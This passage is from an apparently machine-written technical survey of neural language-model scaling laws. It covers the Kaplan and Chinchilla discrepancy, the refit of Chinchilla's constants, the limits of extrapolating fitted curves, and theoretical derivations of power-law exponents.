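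Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. They began with Chinchilla's loss formula and asked what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if it were true. For the models in the Chinchilla study, total and non-embedding parameters are related by about

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. Embeddings are thus 83 per cent of the total when N is a million, half when it is ten million and under 5 per cent when it is a billion. A relationship that is a power law in total parameters is therefore curved in non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song simulated models over the 2020 range of sizes, fitted a straight line through the curve and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five very small models as a check. The same runs gave 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without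 them.

How parameters are counted explains nearly the whole gap in Pearce and Song's analysis but less than half in Porian and colleagues'. Much of this difference arises because Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88. Both groups found that the learning-rate schedule was a minor factor. Neither trained models as large as Hoffmann and colleagues did, and Porian and colleagues point out that all the problems they identified fade as models grow. The 2020 exponent described small models fairly well under one set of choices, and the mistake was extending it to GPT-3 and beyond.

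Pearce and Song also compared the exponents for loss against compute. The exponent is 0.057 in the 2020 study, before the batch-size correction, and between 0.155 and 0.178 in Chinchilla's formula. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute at an exponent of 0.178 and a million times at 0.05. But the 2020 law has no constant for irreducible loss, so the two studies' exponents do not measure the same thing. When Pearce and Song fitted a law without that constant to small models simulated from Chinchilla's formula, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. It is therefore hard to tell how fast a model improves from an exponent without knowing its formula and the range over which it was fitted.

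### The refit of Chinchilla's constants

Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates of the best split did not quite agree. For Gopher's budget, the formula implied a model of about 40 billion parameters, and the method based on training curves implied 67 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced this to errors in the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They set aside five runs with very little text per parameter and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

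| Constant | Published | Refit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

One error was rounding. The paper printed the fitted value of β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The more serious error was in the fitting program, which averaged the prediction errors over the runs instead of adding them. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants. A lead Chinchilla author confirmed this.

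The same fault produced confidence intervals that were far too narrow. To get their intervals, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, and each time the program stopped close to where it started. They put the exponent for N between 0.454 and 0.455, while Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide, centred on 0.51. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

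With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or 1.97 before rounding the terms. The total has changed by less than 0.04 nats, but the data term has halved, offset mainly by a larger irreducible constant. The fit therefore determines the total loss much more precisely than the individual terms.

The change does affect the best split between parameters and tokens, though. At Chinchilla's size, the published constants imply that a 1 per cent increase in tokens reduces loss more than a 1 per cent increase in parameters, and that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter. Under the refit, the two increases have nearly equal effects, and the best use of Chinchilla's compute is a model with 73 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind built. The corrected formula therefore supports the paper's main recommendation. The best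 ratio is still quite uncertain at larger scales, since at 10²⁶ operations the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem in the Chinchilla paper, whose parameter counts differ by up to 15.2 per cent from those that a standard formula gives for the same networks. The problem proved harmless, because the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. When they deliberately distorted the counts, multiplying every count by the same number left α almost unchanged, but adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters moved it anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out embeddings is similar to subtracting a fixed number, since it removes a larger share of a small model than of a large one. Their result shows that the fit is robust to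 miscounting, but it adds no new training runs, because they used the reconstructed data and code from the refit.

The ratio of 20 is also meant only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text than that ratio gives, because a smaller model costs less per use.

### How a scaling law differs from a convergence theorem

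Both kinds of claim can take the form "error falls as a power of scale", and they differ in almost everything else:

| | Convergence theorem | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified over | Every data distribution that meets the assumptions | One recipe on one source of data |
| Range covered | All sample sizes beyond some point, often unknown | Scales at or near those in the study |
| Constants | Often unspecified | Fitted, and necessary for any prediction |
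| Held fixed | The estimator and the class of problems | The recipe, with settings either frozen or retuned |
| Warrant | A proof | A good fit and successful forecasts |
| What would refute it | An error in the proof | A run that follows the recipe and misses the curve |

A theorem covers cases that nobody has examined, but a scaling law can be extended to new data only by repeating the experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and found exponents for N of 0.50 and 0.53. That is encouraging, but it is evidence about only three datasets. Unlike a minimax theorem, a scaling law also doesn't rule out a better method. It describes what one recipe achieves, and a better recipe would produce a different curve.

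An asymptotic theorem is exact in the limit but may be useless at any sample size a statistician will have, whereas a scaling law can be accurate to within a few hundredths of a nat across the models in a study and still give absurd predictions in the limit. Kaplan and colleagues' compute law, for example, predicts a loss of zero as compute grows without bound. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this law contradicts their data law at around 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, where it predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They concluded that the laws had to break down by that point. Chinchilla's formula has a sensible limit, but a later refit changed its value from 1.69 to 1.82.

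Theorists can often ignore constants, because the rate alone determines which method is eventually better, but a developer choosing the size of the next model needs them. If all the parameter counts were wrong by the same factor, the exponents would not change and the developer would still train a model of the wrong size. Although the constants are the most useful part of a scaling law in practice, they are also the least general, because they do not carry over to another tokeniser.

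It is easy to misjudge what a scaling law holds fixed. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup and usually the same batch size for every model, which handicapped the small models and changed the exponent for N, even though it looks like a controlled experiment. Porian and colleagues retuned the settings for each size, so they held the quality of the tuning fixed instead. Ideally, they note, the loss for a given N and D would be the lowest that any architecture and training method could reach, but in practice researchers measure one configuration.

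The 2020 paper states that its laws had no solid theoretical explanation, which makes it hard to know when to trust them. Hoffmann and colleagues offered a partial justification. They divided a model's loss into the loss of a perfect predictor, the extra loss of the best network of that size, and the extra loss from imperfect training. This division is always possible, but it does not imply that the extra losses follow power laws, or that the last of them depends on D alone. They also cited two theorems, one about two-layer networks and one about the training method, which suggested that both exponents should be about 1/2. The measured values were 0.34 and 0.28. These values do not contradict the theorems, since large transformers do not meet the first theorem's assumptions and the second only limits how fast the error can fall. But the numbers in the law come from the data alone.

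A good fit is weak support by itself, because different formulas can fit the same runs. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with one that combines the effects of size and data differently. On one large set of runs, both account for more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss, but the new formula's error was a third as large when extrapolating in model size. Forecasts are a better test. Porian and colleagues used their law to choose the settings for a run larger than those they had fitted, and its loss fell on the predicted trend. Chinchilla was also a coarse test of a forecast. It showed that a smaller model trained on more text beats Gopher, but many exponents below 0.73 would also have implied that result. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

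A scaling law is easy to refute in principle, but in practice researchers can usually explain a miss away. The loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so a much larger miss counts against the law. But Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of well-tuned settings, and if so, a researcher can blame any miss on poor tuning. Researchers also remove runs that don't fit, such as the one-layer networks in 2020 and the five outliers in the refit, some of which had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models with similar compute. These exclusions are reasonable, but with each one, researchers change the range the law covers after seeing where it fails. They can avoid this problem by writing down the training recipe and the forecast before the run.

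### Fitting a curve or teaching a student

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that deep learning differs from classical statistics in more than the form of its claims. His essay *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* (Windows on Theory) compares two pictures of learning, a statistician fitting a model to noisy data and a student learning a piece of mathematics by working through exercises. He accepts that the equations and code of deep learning match the first picture, but thinks its behaviour is closer to the second.

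In classical statistics, some intermediate model size is best, because a larger model can come closer to the truth but also fits more of the noise in its data. The formula k/(2n) for the excess loss of a parametric model includes a penalty for fitting noise, since it rises with the number of parameters k. For Gopher, which has nearly one parameter per training token, it would give 0.47 nats, more than the entire reducible loss in Chinchilla's formula. Chinchilla's formula has no penalty for size, and at a fixed number of tokens it always gives a larger model a lower loss.

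Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, review one reason why the trade-off can disappear. When they fit polynomials to noisy data, the error on new data falls and then rises as the number of coefficients grows, as the classical account predicts. It peaks when there are as many coefficients as data points. Beyond the peak it falls again, because many polynomials now fit the data perfectly and the training method favours simple ones. So a large parameter count need not increase the error on new data, although language models trained on each text once differ from a polynomial that passes through every data point.

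Barak's other main contrast is between gradual and sudden improvement. In many statistical problems, reducing the error to ε takes about k/ε² examples, so if n examples give 90 per cent accuracy, getting to 95 per cent takes about 3n more. One expects extra data to bring finer distinctions but no new abilities. A student, by contrast, may practise for a while and then suddenly grasp a concept. Barak thinks deep learning is more like the student. He points to sudden improvements on some benchmarks as Google's PaLM models grew, with the caveat that the charts showing them contain only three model sizes.

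The scaling laws support the statistician's view on this point. With β at 0.28, halving the data term takes 12 times as much text, compared with 4 times in the statistical example, so returns diminish faster. But the laws describe loss, while Windows on Theory describes skills. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss might hide apparent qualitative changes in capability. They had measured only the loss, so their curves could not show whether it does.

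## Where training runs operate

The operating range is the span of model size, data and compute in which developers train systems. It has grown fast: the largest standard runs in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues took about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, Chinchilla about 6 × 10²³ and GPT-4, by Ord's figures, about 2 × 10²⁵. Researchers fit scaling laws to smaller runs and use them to plan larger ones, so the most important run is usually larger than any used to fit the law.

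### Three regions of a learning curve

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, divided the curve of error against training data into three regions. In the small-data region, a model has too few examples to learn much. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), which extends their work, describes performance there as equal to that of the best guess from the overall distribution of outputs, such as always choosing the most common label. In the power-law region, each new example helps the model predict unseen ones, and the error follows a straight line on log-log axes. In the irreducible region, the curve levels off, for instance because some labels in the data are wrong.

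The picture was a sketch. Hestness and colleagues did not reach its last region, the error floor, in any real application and confirmed it only on toy problems. Two years later, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* still placed most large-scale applications in the power-law region. It extended each application's learning curve to estimate how much data the field would need to reach a target error. Language would need the most because it had the poorest scaling exponents.

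The floor region has no sharp boundary. Whether a run still counts as in the power-law region depends on whether one first subtracts the floor from the loss, and the floor is an estimate.

### The breakdown that the 2020 laws implied

Kaplan and colleagues calculated from the exponents of their own scaling laws that the laws must fail near 10²⁴ operations. Under their advice for allocating compute (C), the number of tokens (D) grows as C^0.27. In their data law, the lowest possible loss falls as D^(−0.095), which under that advice is C^(−0.026). But in their compute law, the loss falls as C^(−0.050). The loss in the compute law starts higher and falls faster, so it eventually drops below the lowest loss possible under the data law for that much text. At 10²⁴ operations, the compute law gives a loss of about 1.67 nats.

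By Ord's figure, GPT-4 used about 20 times more compute than that, so training did not stop at the crossing. Much of the conflict came from the earlier advice on allocating compute. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended, the same data law lets the loss fall as C^(−0.048), almost as fast as the compute law. The crossing showed that the two formulas and the earlier advice could not all hold at larger scales, but it gave no reliable estimate of where learning from text ends.

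### Curves that agree where there are data

Chinchilla's formula includes a floor on the loss, while the 2020 compute law does not. The table shows the loss, in nats, that each gives with compute divided optimally under that formula. The last column uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit.

| Compute | 2020 law | Chinchilla, published | Chinchilla, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.96 | 2.99 | 2.93 |
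| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.67 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.83 | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

From 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, the losses predicted by the 2020 law and the published Chinchilla formula stay within 0.05 nats of each other. At 10²⁶ they are almost half a nat apart. The 2020 law drops below the Chinchilla formula's loss floor at about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, close to the compute used to train Chinchilla. The two studies used different text and tokenisers, so the near-agreement in level is partly luck, and the shapes of the curves are more informative than their levels.

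A curve with a floor can pass for a shallower curve without one. If the reducible loss falls with exponent γ, the slope of the total loss on log-log axes is

γ × (reducible loss / total loss)

For Chinchilla's formula, γ is about 0.154. At 10²⁰ operations, the reducible part of the loss is 0.91 of 2.60 nats, so the slope is 0.054, close to the 2020 law's 0.050. At 10²⁶ operations, the slope is 0.009. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

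Closer analysis of the small runs could not have settled the matter, because the two curves differ by less than 0.05 nats over a thousandfold range of compute. That is not much more than the random variation between runs, which is about 0.02 nats.

### Variance-limited and resolution-limited training

One can also describe where a training run sits in its operating range by which resource is scarce. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two regimes, each of which can apply to data or to model size.

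In the variance-limited regime, the network is fixed while the dataset grows large. The average loss on D training examples differs from the true average by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/D. If the outcome of training responds smoothly to such fluctuations, the gap between the test loss and the best loss this network can reach shrinks as 1/D. The exponent is 1, as in the classical formula k/(2n), and does not depend on the architecture or the dataset. A similar argument for a fixed dataset and an ever wider network gives an exponent of 1 in the width, or 1/2 in the number of parameters, which grows as the square of the width. Bahri and colleagues observed these exponents in several kinds of network, but they did not prove the result for the usual method of training on small random batches.

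In the resolution-limited regime, either data or parameters are effectively unlimited, and the other resource grows. If the inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions and the network predicts separately in each small piece of it, halving the width of the pieces takes 2^d times as many examples or parameters. Because of this curse of dimensionality, the scaling exponents are small, and the data determine them. In experiments on images, changing the inputs or adding noise to them strongly affected the exponents, but merging the labels into broader classes did not. The predicted relationship between the exponents and d held in artificial problems but was less clear on standard datasets.

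Some researchers dispute that the data determine the exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents are fixed and that architecture and data change only the coefficients. It derives an exponent of 1/3 for model size from the effects of width and depth, which is close to Chinchilla's 0.34.

Large language models look resolution-limited, since their scaling exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 are far below 1. The match is imperfect because neither model size nor dataset size is effectively infinite, and usual practice is closer to the proportional limit. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that statisticians have likewise moved from classical asymptotic reasoning to finite-sample guarantees and proportional asymptotics.

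The variance-limited argument and Chinchilla's formula give different limits for a model of fixed size trained on ever more text. On the variance-limited argument, the remaining error from limited data eventually shrinks as 1/D, so a thousand times more text leaves 0.1 per cent of it. Chinchilla's formula keeps the exponent at 0.28, so the same increase leaves 14 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues built the 1/D behaviour into their joint formula for size and data, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not. If the argument holds for transformers, Chinchilla's formula has the wrong limit in this direction, however well it fits. Testing this would require training small models on far more text than usual.

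### Corrections for finite budgets

Chinchilla's formula gives model size one exponent at every scale. According to Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, this implicitly assumes that finite training runs already behave as they would in the infinite limit. They study a simplified model of learning in which the data contain infinitely many patterns of decreasing importance and a larger network captures more of them. Under their assumptions, the error from limited size is approximately

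A₀/N^α + A₁/N^(α+g) − A₂/N^(α+f)

where all the constants are positive. The first term wins in the end. Until then, the second makes the slope steeper than α and the third makes it shallower, so the measured exponent can drift up or down as models grow. This pre-asymptotic stretch can be very long. With a g of 0.125, the value in one of their tests, the second term loses a factor of ten relative to the first only when the model grows 100-million-fold.

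On artificial problems that satisfy the assumptions, the expansion is almost exact. The harder test used Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Zhao and Ren fitted three formulas to the five smallest models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test:

| Formula | Fitted constants | Error on small models | Error on large models |
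|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, no floor | 2 | 4.7% | 22.0% |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Power law with a floor and corrections | 5 | 2.1% | 33.4% |

The formula closest to the theory fitted the small models best but predicted the large ones worst. The ordinary power law with a floor predicted the large models best, and did so again for Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, though with an error of 10.2 per cent. Zhao and Ren attribute the theory-based formula's failure to the five small models spanning only a factor of 20 in size. Over that range the correction terms have almost the same shape, so the fitted terms follow noise. These runs therefore cannot measure the corrections, even if they are real. Training more models within the same range would hardly help, but training models across a wider range would.

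They also used the 245 Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. This time they fitted models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicted larger ones:

| Fit | Exponent for the best N | Error on 23 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, all 221 small runs | 0.67 | 1.92% |
| Power law, 205 small runs with loss up to 3.15 | 0.56 | 1.34% |
| Quadratic in log N and log D, same 205 runs | 0.53 | 0.79% |
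| Reference fit, models of all sizes | 0.48 | – |

The fitted exponent ranged from near the 2020 study's value to near Chinchilla's, depending on which runs the fit included. In Zhao and Ren's theory, the best split between model size and data can change with scale, but settings that are wrong for some of the runs can also make it appear to change. The reconstructed data do not include the learning-rate schedules, so this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The loss cut-off of 3.15 also makes the trimmed power law look better than it otherwise would. It excludes one larger model with a higher loss, and when that model is included, trimming raises the error from 1.96 to 2.34 per cent.

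The quadratic in the table gave the best forecasts for models just beyond the range of the data, even though it has no sensible limit. If one extends it far enough, the loss goes to zero or to infinity.

### Scarce data and broken power laws

Chinchilla's formula also fails at the other end of the operating range. With 1,000 training tokens, its data term alone is 59 nats. Uninformed guessing from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.4. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, list two further problems. The formula never lets a larger model do worse on a fixed amount of data, and it does not distinguish new text from text that the model has already seen. Their replacement is

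L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

Here L₀ is the loss of uninformed guessing, D is the number of unique examples, and T is the number of examples processed, including repeats. The three terms in h represent too small a model, too little training and overfitting. The formula covers all three of Hestness's regions. When h is large, the loss is close to L₀. When h is small, the fraction is nearly h, and with plentiful fresh data the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. As h goes to zero, the loss approaches E.

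The overfitting term matters when data are expensive, as in medical imaging or physics simulation. In Bryant and Liu's experiments with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best network had about 250,000 parameters, and larger ones did worse. Their formula gives a best network size for any fixed amount of data, even with unlimited compute.

Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine sets of runs, including Chinchilla's and four other published sets for language models. For each set, they held back either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data, and predicted their losses from the rest. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, and the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. A rival did better in one test on the digits and one on models trained on simple children's stories. The formula predicts the lowest loss during a run, which may come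 before the end.

One of the rivals in Bryant and Liu's comparison was an older formula for curves with bends, the broken neural scaling law, which Ethan Caballero and colleagues published in 2023. It joins several power laws with smooth transitions. Each transition adds three constants, so a curve with two transitions has nine in total. Unlike the other rivals, this formula can produce a curve that rises with model size. It is good at describing bends that researchers have already seen, but no formula, however flexible, can locate a bend that begins beyond the largest run, because the data contain no sign of it.

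### Which constants the data identify

A set of runs identifies a constant if only a narrow range of values fits well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested this on four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. They fitted Chinchilla's formula by the standard method, which searches from many starting points and keeps the best result. Then they looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared predictions at up to 300 times the largest compute in each set. Among these fits, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

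Part of this spread comes from a poor search for the best fit. The standard method's fitting error was between 2 and 180 per cent above the lowest possible, and a better search would rule out some of the alternatives. But on an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei could guarantee that two fits were both within 1 per cent of the best, and their compute estimates still differed by a factor of 75. An equally strict guarantee was impractical for the real data.

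The factors would seem less alarming if stated as losses, because the curve is almost flat near the floor and a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the table of curves above, the published Chinchilla formula reaches a loss of 1.91 at 10²⁴ operations. The refit predicts that reaching the same loss takes about ten times as much compute, although the two formulas differ by only 0.05 nats at 10²⁴. This discrepancy is tolerable for predicting the next model's loss, but not for estimating how much compute a target loss requires.

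When several fits match the small runs equally well, one of them may still predict larger runs accurately. One of the four sets comes from *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*, a 2026 report by William Held and colleagues. An accurate forecast that far out would be evidence for the law, but the small runs alone could not have shown in advance which fit to trust.

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can find scaling laws. The agents see results from small experiments and have to predict the results of larger ones. Predictions are scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the large runs. On the benchmark's 30 tasks, a standard power law with access to every small result had a median score of 0.455. Meng and colleagues chose the 30 tasks from 60 candidates because this law did badly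 on them, so the score is not typical of power laws.

Eight agent systems scored 0.72 to 0.75 when given all the small-scale results, but only 0.24 to 0.57 when they had to choose and pay for experiments. They tended to buy cheap experiments, which often could not distinguish between rival laws. A simple rule that samped both cheap and expensive experiments in each group did better than one that bought only the cheapest. This is consistent with Zhao and Ren's advice to test a wider range of model sizes instead of more sizes within the same range.

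### A fitted floor as a claim about a limit

Anyone who fits a constant such as Chinchilla's 1.69 and extrapolates the curve appears to make a claim about infinity, just as a convergence theorem does. This is an objection to saying that scaling laws describe a range and not a limit.

The constant in the formula is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows without limit. It also affects predictions at ordinary scales, where it determines how much the curve bends, and training runs can test only that bend. Suppose the true law contains an extra term that is worth 0.13 nats at 10¹⁹ operations and shrinks with an exponent of 0.01. Over the next thousandfold increase in compute, the term falls by less than 0.01 nats, which is about half the random variation between runs. A fit would include nearly all of the term in the floor. But the term vanishes in the limit, so the true floor is about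 0.13 nats lower than the fitted one.

The floors in the published Chinchilla formula and the refit also differ by that amount. The two formulas' predictions agree to within 0.01 nats at 10²² operations, but differ by 0.05 at 10²⁴ and by 0.08 at 10²⁶. The training runs support the predictions at 10²² much better than those at 10²⁶, and they do not support treating either floor as a fact about text. A theorem about a limit does not become less well supported further from the data, because it follows from its assumptions.

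Sometimes researchers assume the limit. Bryant and Liu required their formula to return to uninformed guessing when the model becomes infinitely large and the data and training stay finite. They based this on reasoning about what should happen, and no finite set of runs could confirm it. It is also in tension with the polynomials that Lavie and colleagues fitted, whose error falls again once there are many more coefficients than data points. The formula's good forecasts are evidence about the sizes tested, and would remain so even if the limit were wrong.

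*On the origin of neural scaling laws* trains models to predict the next step of random walks on graphs, and power laws fit their losses about as well as they fit losses on natural language. When a walk's probabilities are known, researchers can calculate the irreducible loss exactly and use it to test the fitted value, but nobody can do this calculation for the text used to train language models.

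## Attempts to derive the power law

A derivation could explain why the loss follows a power law and where the power law should end. Fitting more runs can't explain either, though it can narrow down the constants in a scaling law. Existing derivations start from an assumption about the data and show how the loss must then fall as the model or the dataset grows.

### Adding up what a model has missed

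The simplest derivation treats the data as a ranked list of features. A feature could be a word, a fact or a pattern of grammar, and its importance is how much the loss falls once a model has learned it. Suppose that the k-th feature has importance k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive number, and that a model of size P learns the first P features perfectly and none of the others. Its reducible loss is then the total importance of the features it missed:

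(P + 1)^(−(1+a)) + (P + 2)^(−(1+a)) + (P + 3)^(−(1+a)) + …

When P is large, this sum is close to the area under the curve x^(−(1+a)) from P onwards, which is

P^(−a) / a

So the reducible loss falls as a power of P, with exponent a.

With a = 0.5, the first four features have importances of 1, 0.35, 0.19 and 0.125, and the importances of all the infinitely many features add up to about 2.61. A model that has learned 100 features misses 2/√100, or 0.2, which is 7.7 per cent of the total. With 400 features it misses 0.1, so every fourfold increase in size halves the loss.

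A different list of features would give a different curve. If each feature were half as important as the one before, each additional feature would halve the remaining loss, so the loss would fall exponentially. If the list followed the power law but stopped at feature M, the loss would be (P^(−a) − M^(−a))/a. This curve bends downwards from the straight line on log-log axes, and the loss reaches zero at P = M.

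Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, use the same sum to get separate laws for model size, data and training steps. They call the rank of the last learned feature the frontier and ask how fast each resource moves it. For model size they simply assume that the frontier grows as N^c, with c at most 1. For data they derive the answer. A pattern with frequency p is absent from D examples with probability (1 − p)^D, so a model has probably seen the pattern only if p is above roughly 1/D. If frequencies fall as k^(−(1+a)), the frontier is near D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as

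D^(−a/(1+a))

At a = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3, so halving the loss takes eight times as much data. Adding training steps is less effective than adding data, because training favours frequent patterns. For a simplified type of network, Zou and colleagues find that the exponent for steps is at most half the exponent for data, so halving the loss takes at least 64 times as many steps.

The frontier is gradual. A pattern expected to appear once in the training data is missing 37 per cent of the time, and one at twice its rank is missing 70 per cent of the time. The exponent stays the same because this blurred region widens in proportion to the frontier's rank. It also stays the same if a model needs to see a pattern several times to learn it.

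Zou and colleagues tested the laws on an artificial task with 1,000 tokens whose frequencies they chose, and the data exponents matched the predictions. This confirms the algebra but is little evidence that the laws hold for text. They also present the 2020 and Chinchilla advice on splitting compute as correct for different bottlenecks. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Porian and colleagues, who traced the disagreement to flaws in the 2020 set-up.

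### A model with an exact solution

Maloney, Roberts and Sully's *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) models the learning procedure explicitly, instead of assuming that a model learns the first P features. Each example has M hidden features, and the kth feature is drawn from a normal distribution with variance proportional to k^(−(1+a)). The correct answer is a randomly weighted sum of all M features. The learner sees only N random mixtures of these features, and fits one parameter to each mixture by linear regression on D examples.

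They calculated the average test error for large N, D and M with the ratios between them held fixed. This is the proportional limit, with the number of hidden features as a third quantity. The exact solution for plain regression has a spike in the error where N equals D, like the one in the polynomials that Lavie and colleagues fitted. A well-chosen penalty on large parameters removes the spike, and the error in simulations then closely follows

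loss = L₀ × [(1/N + 1/D)^a − (1/M)^a]

where L₀ is a constant. The last term hardly matters while M is much larger than N and D. Leaving it out, and setting a to 0.5, gives these losses as multiples of L₀:

| Examples (D) | N fixed at 1,000 | N equal to D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

With N fixed, the curve flattens because the learner can use only part of the spectrum, the list of variances. N mixtures can distinguish at most N directions in the data, and D examples can reveal at most D. The smaller of the two numbers determines how far down the list the learner gets. Features beyond that point still contribute to the loss, so increasing the larger number doesn't help.

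Reaching the end of the hidden list has a different effect. If the training answers contain no noise, the loss drops to zero once N and D both exceed M. If they do contain noise, the loss ends up falling as the noise variance times M/(2D), which is the classical formula k/(2n) with M in place of k. For a below 1, as in language models, improvement with data would then speed up. Maloney and colleagues noted in 2022 that no experiment with language models had shown this change. So in their model a plateau is a sign that one resource is scarce, and not that the learner has run out of things to learn. (The model leaves irreducible loss out of the test error, so it has no floor of that kind.)

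The assumption about variances has some support. Maloney and colleagues found approximate power laws in a collection of small photographs and in Wikipedia text that GPT-2's first layer had converted into numbers. Each held over a few powers of ten and stopped at the number of inputs or the number of examples, whichever was smaller. Passing the photographs through a layer of random nonlinear units extended the power law, which a linear layer could not do. This suggests how a network might keep finding useful features after exhausting the raw inputs.

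The set-up is still far from a language model. Its features are random, whereas a transformer learns its own, and the regression is always trained to completion, so the solution does not cover the effect of compute. The hidden features are also Gaussian (they follow bell curves), and Maleki and colleagues list going beyond Gaussian data in proportional limits as an open direction.

The solution gives model size and data the same exponent, a. This is compatible with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of Chinchilla, which gives 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data. However, the tail alone doesn't determine the exponent. Zou and colleagues start from the same kind of tail but get a/(1+a) for data, because in their account most examples don't contain a given rare pattern, while in the regression every example contains a little of every feature.

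### Exponents from the statistics of text

In both accounts, a is a free parameter that can be chosen to match any measured exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the exponent for data from two measured properties of a text.

The first property is how quickly context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Let H(n) be the average uncertainty, in nats, for a perfect predictor that sees the previous n tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap between H(n) and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ). The second property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. To measure this link, they count how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart, compare the counts with those expected by chance, and take the strongest pattern in the resulting table. They assume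 that its strength falls as n^(−β).

The derivation then takes three steps:

1. In a sample of D tokens, the pair frequencies contain random errors of about 1/√D. A link at distance n stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than that, so the model can use context up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)).
2. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining reducible loss comes from the context it cannot yet use.
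3. Putting the distance from the first step into n^(−γ) gives a reducible loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured both properties on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

| | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

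On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and cut the reducible loss by 35 per cent.

To test this, Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers modelled on GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch on different amounts of text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their confidence intervals, for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and to all 8 points on WikiText. A stricter test used a separate learning curve for each context length n. If the theory is right, rescaling these curves by the predicted powers of n should make them coincide, and they very nearly did. The curves for the LLaMA-style models on TinyStories were an exception, lining up best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, below the measured range.

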